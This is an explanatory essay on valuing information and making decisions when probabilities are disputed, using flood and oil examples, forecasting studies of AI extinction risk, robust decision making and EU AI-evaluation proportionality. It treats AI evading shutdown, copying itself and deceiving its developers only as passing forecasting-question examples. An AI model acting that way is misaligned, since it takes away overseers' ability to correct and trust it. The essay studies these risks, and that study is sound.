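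Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano have a different objection, that averages make less sense for a one-time decision. In a textbook example, a company owns land with a 25% chance of containing oil. It can sell the land for $90,000, or drill for $100,000 and earn $800,000 if there is oil. Drilling yields an average profit of $100,000, so the company should drill, and perfect information is worth $142,500. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano consider this absurd, since the company could find out for certain by drilling for $100,000. They propose paying at most $90,000 for information, so that selling the land would always cover the cost.

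The $142,500 is correct for a company that cares only about its average profit. Drilling a dry well costs $100,000 and also loses the chance to sell the land for $90,000, so avoiding a 75% chance of that loss is worth 0.75 × $190,000 = $142,500. But a company that paid this much would lose $52,500 if the land was dry, which a small company might not be able to afford.

The usual solution is to give large losses extra weight in the value *V*, which can change both the decision and the reason for seeking information. If a flood would bankrupt the town, the town might treat the loss of 1,000 as if it were 3,000. Going unprotected would then cost 17.7 on average, so the town would buy protection. Learning the type of river would be worth 6.3, mainly because the town would probably find that it could stop paying for protection.

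All these calculations also need a starting probability. The same method could rank forecasting questions by how much their answers would improve a decision, but it would need a starting probability there too. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that the standard approach uses a single precise probability distribution. If half the town's council puts the chance of a dangerous river at 1% and the other half at 50%, both halves will consider the geologists' test almost worthless, while someone who puts the chance at 20% would gladly pay 4 for it.

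## How can effort be directed when the probabilities are themselves in doubt?

The town council couldn't agree on whether to buy the geologists' test because its members disagreed about the chance that the river was dangerous. People who study rare catastrophes often face the same problem. They can ask each side what would change its mind, and measure that. If no affordable measurement would change either side's mind, they can direct effort in ways that depend less on the disputed probability.

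### Asking people what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the first approach on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and that would raise that estimate a lot if they occurred. The interviewer asked them to suppose that one of these events had happened and to repeat the exercise for a later date. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram showing how much each event would change the chance of what comes after it.

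The institute's staff turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One expert worried about a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of their lives. The answer to the resulting question is "yes" if any of several events happens by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters then judged the questions, spending about a minute on each of the 75 and later about 20 minutes on each of 13. They estimated how likely each event was and what chance of extinction they would assign if it happened. The chance of extinction if it didn't happen follows by arithmetic.

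### Scoring a question

The institute calls its score the value of information, but it measures how far an answer would move a belief, not how much it would improve a decision. Let *U* be extinction and *c* the event in the question. The score is

P(*c*) × D(P(*U*|*c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U*|not *c*), P(*U*)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is

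D(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

This is the improvement that the forecaster expects in their own logarithmic score from learning the answer. Someone who is already nearly certain has little to gain, so the researchers divide by the most that the person could gain, which is the value of being told for sure whether *U* will happen:

−P(*U*) ln P(*U*) − (1 − P(*U*)) ln(1 − P(*U*)).

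One superforecaster gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and the warning shot a 0.5% chance of happening. If it did happen, this person's estimate would rise to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%. The divergence is 0.367 in the first case and 0.00015 in the second, so the score is

0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0020.

The maximum for someone who starts at 0.1% is 0.0079, so the question achieves 25% of it. The share is this high for an event with a 1-in-200 chance because this person expects half of the total risk to come in worlds where the warning shot happens. For someone who gave the event a 20% chance but would only double their estimate, to 0.2%, if it happened, the question would achieve just 1.3% of the maximum.

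### How the questions compared

The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten AI questions they had chosen, mainly for popularity, from forecasting websites, mostly Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (*p* = .025). Among questions resolving later, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = .10).

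The best question scored 6.34% of the maximum. It asks whether, by 2050, AI systems will kill more than a million people without any human intending it, after which experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The best popular question scored 0.28%. It asks whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI. These two questions resolve more than twenty years apart, but the best interview question resolving by 2030, the warning shot, still scored 3.55%.

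Both high scores depend heavily on one person. The superforecaster in the example above contributed most of the 3.55%, and the other seven average about 0.5%. Without that superforecaster's answer, the interview questions resolving by 2030 would still be about six times as informative as the popular ones.

The way the researchers chose the questions is a bigger problem for the comparison. The superforecasters who judged the final list had also helped select it from the 75, while nobody had screened the popular questions for how informative they were. As a check, the researchers included two interview questions picked at random from those that did badly in the first round. These two questions scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best popular questions. Much of the advantage may therefore come from writing many questions and discarding most of them, and someone could also select from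 the hundreds of questions already on the websites.

The two sets also covered different topics.

| Topic | Questions from interviews | Questions on forecasting websites |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harm caused by AI | 20% | 7% |

This looks like the lamp-post effect, since clear questions are easier to write about a test score than about whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. But the websites don't look for questions that bear on extinction, and their users choose what they enjoy forecasting. Two of the popular questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

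Which questions count as informative also depends on who is asked. Eleven experts, who gave extinction an average chance of 17%, judged some of the same questions. The one they found most informative was whether the world would still have no aligned, human-level AI by 2070, which scored 14.7% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. One of the popular questions, whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, came third. The experts found questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those resolving by 2030.

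The superforecasters preferred questions about harm that AI had visibly done. Such questions can be informative without being much use as warnings, because a government that changes its mind only after a million deaths has done so too late.

### Stated changes of mind

All of these scores rely on people's predictions of how they would react, and nobody has yet observed whether they react that way. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again as the questions resolve, starting in 2030.

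The predictions already show signs of being unreliable. Many forecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, implying that extinction together with the event was more likely than extinction alone. Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk under all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. Their average estimate would rise about elevenfold if all four went badly and fall by 70% if none did. But between the main survey and this one, two of the seven had raised their overall estimates about fourfold, which lifted the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%. News about AI or the exercise itself may have caused these increases, which were larger than a "yes" to most of the questions would have produced in those two people.

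The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for important, well-funded topics. Experts were happy to suggest questions but much less willing to judge them. A cheaper option is to let the public forecast. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put the extinction question and four of the best indicators online for anyone to answer, although the researchers suspected that such complicated questions would be less fun and attract fewer people.

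### Mutual information

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a closely related score, mutual information. It compares the chance that a person gives to each combination of answers with what the chance would be if the two questions had nothing to do with each other:

I(*U*; *C*) = Σ P(*u*, *c*) ln [P(*u*, *c*) / (P(*u*) P(*c*))],

where the sum covers the four combinations of "yes" and "no". If the questions are unrelated, the score is zero. If a person's answers are consistent, it equals the institute's score.

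The post differs in how it treats inconsistent answers. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. They then consider a related event with even odds, and put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the event happens and 6% if it doesn't. The last two estimates imply an overall chance of 13%. The institute's survey asked people to correct such contradictions. The post keeps the original 10% in the formula, on the grounds that a question that changed someone's mind must be informative.

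That rewards the wrong thing if the aim is to decide what to measure. Suppose the person had answered 13% whether or not the event happened. Learning the answer would be worthless to them, but the formula would still give the question 1.4% of the maximum, more than most of the interview questions resolving by 2030 received. Thinking about the question was useful, but the person can do that without waiting for the answer.

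The post also reports a small test of using a language model to write questions with less effort. At a forecasting conference in 2023, half the participants wrote questions that might bear on a hard problem, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged these alongside the model's questions, without knowing who or what had written each one. On average, the model's questions scored higher. Models have improved a great deal since then, so writing questions is probably no longer much of an obstacle, though people still have to judge them.

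### Bringing the two sides together

A question can be informative to each side and still leave them as far apart as before. In the 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about AI, the institute therefore looked for questions that would bring their views closer together. Such a project is called an adversarial collaboration because opponents agree to work together to find out why they disagree.

The project brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI risk for eight weeks, according to the summary by Hadshar and the institute's other researchers. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned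 participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to the risk.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. Such stalemates also occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

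Even the best question resolving by 2030, about AI copying itself and evading shutdown, should close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Questions on some popular topics, including AI's effect on economic growth over the next few years, would hardly have narrowed the gap.

Good questions of this kind are hard to find for a mathematical reason. People who reason consistently expect an answer to leave their estimate unchanged on average, since otherwise they would change it now. So if both sides give a "yes" the same chance, the average gap between their estimates after the answer must equal the gap today, unless an answer would reverse which side's estimate is higher. A question can be expected to bring them together only if they also disagree about what the answer will be.

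The two groups agreed about much of the future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

People may not need to agree on the probabilities to agree on policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". If so, research that brought everyone to the same estimate would be worth very little. The argument doesn't hold for every policy, since a country might pay far more to avoid the larger risk. But it suggests first working out which of the disputed policies depend on the estimate.

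### Choosing what works under many assumptions

A single probability can hide how little anyone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The strength of the evidence for a risk is called its belief, and 100% minus the strength of the evidence against it is called its plausibility. An expert might describe a risk as "about 30%" whether its belief is 28% and its plausibility 32%, or its belief is 5% and its plausibility 55%, but only the first risk is well understood.

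However, people can't decide what to do from a range alone. In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method to help with this, now called robust decision making. Analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They run the plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, and change it so that it fails less often or less badly. They look for a plan that does tolerably well under most of the assumptions, even if it isn't the best under any of them.

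RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in southern California. The agency's plan did badly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water more than expected, and less rain seeped into the ground. Nobody could say how likely this combination was, but the agency could now watch for signs that it was developing and consider changes to prepare for it, such as saving more water early on.

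The town could do the same. Suppose it can also build a low bank, which costs 3 a year and prevents 80% of the flood damage. The table shows each option's average yearly cost and its largest regret, which is the most the town could lose by not having chosen the best option for its type of river.

| Option | Cost on a safe river | Cost on a dangerous river | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 50 | 40 |
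| Low bank | 3.2 | 13 | 3 |
| Full protection | 10 | 10 | 9 |

For someone who knows whether the river is dangerous, the low bank is always close to the best choice but never the best. It has the lowest expected cost if the chance of a dangerous river is between about 6% and 69%, so councillors who put that chance at 50% should support it. Those who put it at 1% would rather do nothing, but by their own estimate the bank costs only 1.8 a year more, so they might well accept it to end the argument.

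The method's weakness is that someone has to decide which assumptions to include. If a councillor insists on considering a river that floods every other year, the low bank's largest regret jumps to 93 and full protection becomes the safest choice by this measure, even if nobody believes the river floods that often. Leaving out that assumption means treating it as too unlikely to matter, which is a judgement about probability. RAND's analysts usually handle this by showing people the conditions in which a plan fails and letting them decide whether to worry. This is easier than giving an exact probability, but it still requires a judgement about how likely those conditions are.

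The method also works only if a tolerable option exists. For some catastrophes there may be no equivalent of the low bank, and every plan may be terrible under some assumption that serious people hold.

Forecasting can help once a plan is in place. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to imagine several possible futures and write clusters of short-term questions whose answers would give early signs of which one is coming. The town might build the low bank now and agree to raise it if the river comes within half a metre of the top twice in ten years, so that the council would have to agree only on what counts as a warning.

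### Keeping some effort for unexplored areas

Robust decision making can test a plan only against dangers that somebody has thought of. To find others, an organisation can reserve a fixed share of its effort for areas that its usual ranking would neglect, and choose those areas by lottery or by a rule that excludes well-studied topics.

Suppose a research group has 20 years of an analyst's time, and a year spent on a familiar danger is worth 1. A year spent on an unexplored one produces nothing by itself, but has a 5% chance of showing that work there would be worth 10 a year. If the group spends everything on the familiar danger, it gets 20. If it spends the first two years on two unexplored dangers, it has a 9.75% chance of at least one discovery, and the expected value of the remaining 18 years is

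18 × (0.9025 × 1 + 0.0975 × 10) ≈ 33.8.

The group doesn't need to trust the 5% estimate, because the reserve is worthwhile if the chance of a discovery is above about 0.6%. If there is nothing to find, the group loses only a tenth of its output. A modest reserve is therefore robust in the same sense as the low bank.

In 1995 Robert Williams, director of the institute that ran the Hubble Space Telescope, used his reserved observing time to point the telescope at an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days. Some astronomers had expected the picture to show little, but it showed about 3,000 galaxies and became one of Hubble's best-known results. This example shows that a reserve can succeed but not how often, because reserves that find nothing tend to be forgotten.

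The calculation also assumes that a year's work is enough to recognise an important danger. Galaxies show up in a photograph, but a year spent studying a neglected catastrophe may leave an analyst as unsure as before. Money reserved for neglected topics also tends to return to familiar ones, as Stoeger and colleagues found with exploratory grants in genetics. An organisation that wants a real reserve has to check how the money was spent and accept that it will seem wasted for many years.

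### Acting before measuring

Sometimes it is better to skip the measurement and protect against the danger, provided the protection would be worth buying even at the lowest probability that anyone credible believes. If a loss of 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance of happening each year, protection that prevents it is worth buying at any price below 1 a year. At 0.5 a year, the town could buy it without studying the river, even if the highest expert estimate of the risk were fifty times the lowest. Protection that works against several dangers at once, such as spare generators or stores of food, is more likely to be worth its price because the risks add up.

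The delay in getting better evidence can also justify acting before it arrives. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of these chemicals. At the time, research flights over Antarctica were still collecting the measurements that would link the chemicals to the ozone hole there. The treaty provided for regular reviews of the science, and in 1990 the countries agreed to stop using the main chlorofluorocarbons altogether.

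They had more evidence than people have about many feared catastrophes, and industry expected to find substitutes. But many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. Because precautions can create unmeasured dangers of their own, people who follow "better safe than sorry" can't always tell which choice is the safe one. There are also too many conceivable catastrophes to protect against all of them. The approach works best for protection that is cheap, easy to reverse or useful in any case. The case for expensive protection, such as a long halt to a technology, still depends on the disputed probability.

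### How much testing to demand

Regulators can't always choose between measuring a risk and acting on it, because their job is to make others measure it. Since August 2025, European Union law has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate whether those models pose serious risks to society. It also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues try to work out what proportionality means for a test. Several of them work for the European AI Office, which enforces the rules, though they write in a personal capacity.

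They weigh how much a test reveals about a risk against its burden on the company. A test has to pass three checks.

- It must be suitable, which means that it tells the regulator enough to be worth considering. It should be realistic, relevant to the risk, scientifically rigorous, and neither so easy nor so hard that every model gets the same result.
- It must be necessary, which means that no less burdensome test would be at least as informative. Burden includes money, computing time and staff, but also intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model.
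- It must be balanced, so that the burden isn't clearly excessive for what the test reveals. This depends on how dangerous the model seems and on the size of the company.

One example is the risk that criminals will use AI to find unknown security flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of three tests, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in real life, but one that passes might still be harmless. BountyBench is closer to the work of real security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws, gives the most reliable results and appears to cost the most. All three can be necessary because each is the cheapest way to get some level of information. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if a model passes.

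Suppose a cheap test costs 1, a thorough one costs 20, and 70% of models fail the cheap one. Giving the thorough test only to models that pass the cheap one costs an average of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 per model. If every model passes, the average is 21, and the cheap test is a waste of money. The most advanced models, which the law is about, are the most likely to pass. Stopping after a failed test is safe only if the model had the right tools and was really trying.

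Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to compare informational value across tests, or to weigh it against burden, and that the final choice requires a value judgement. The third check is also somewhat circular, because the regulator needs an estimate of the risk to decide how much testing is reasonable, and the testing is meant to produce that estimate. The article suggests starting from rough signs, such as how a company trained its model and how many people will use it, and updating the estimate after each round. It also gives considerable weight to the precautionary principle, which is part of EU law, and so favours testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate, though it doesn't say how confident they need to be. This approach puts much of the burden of uncertainty on the company, which seems fair since the company built the model.
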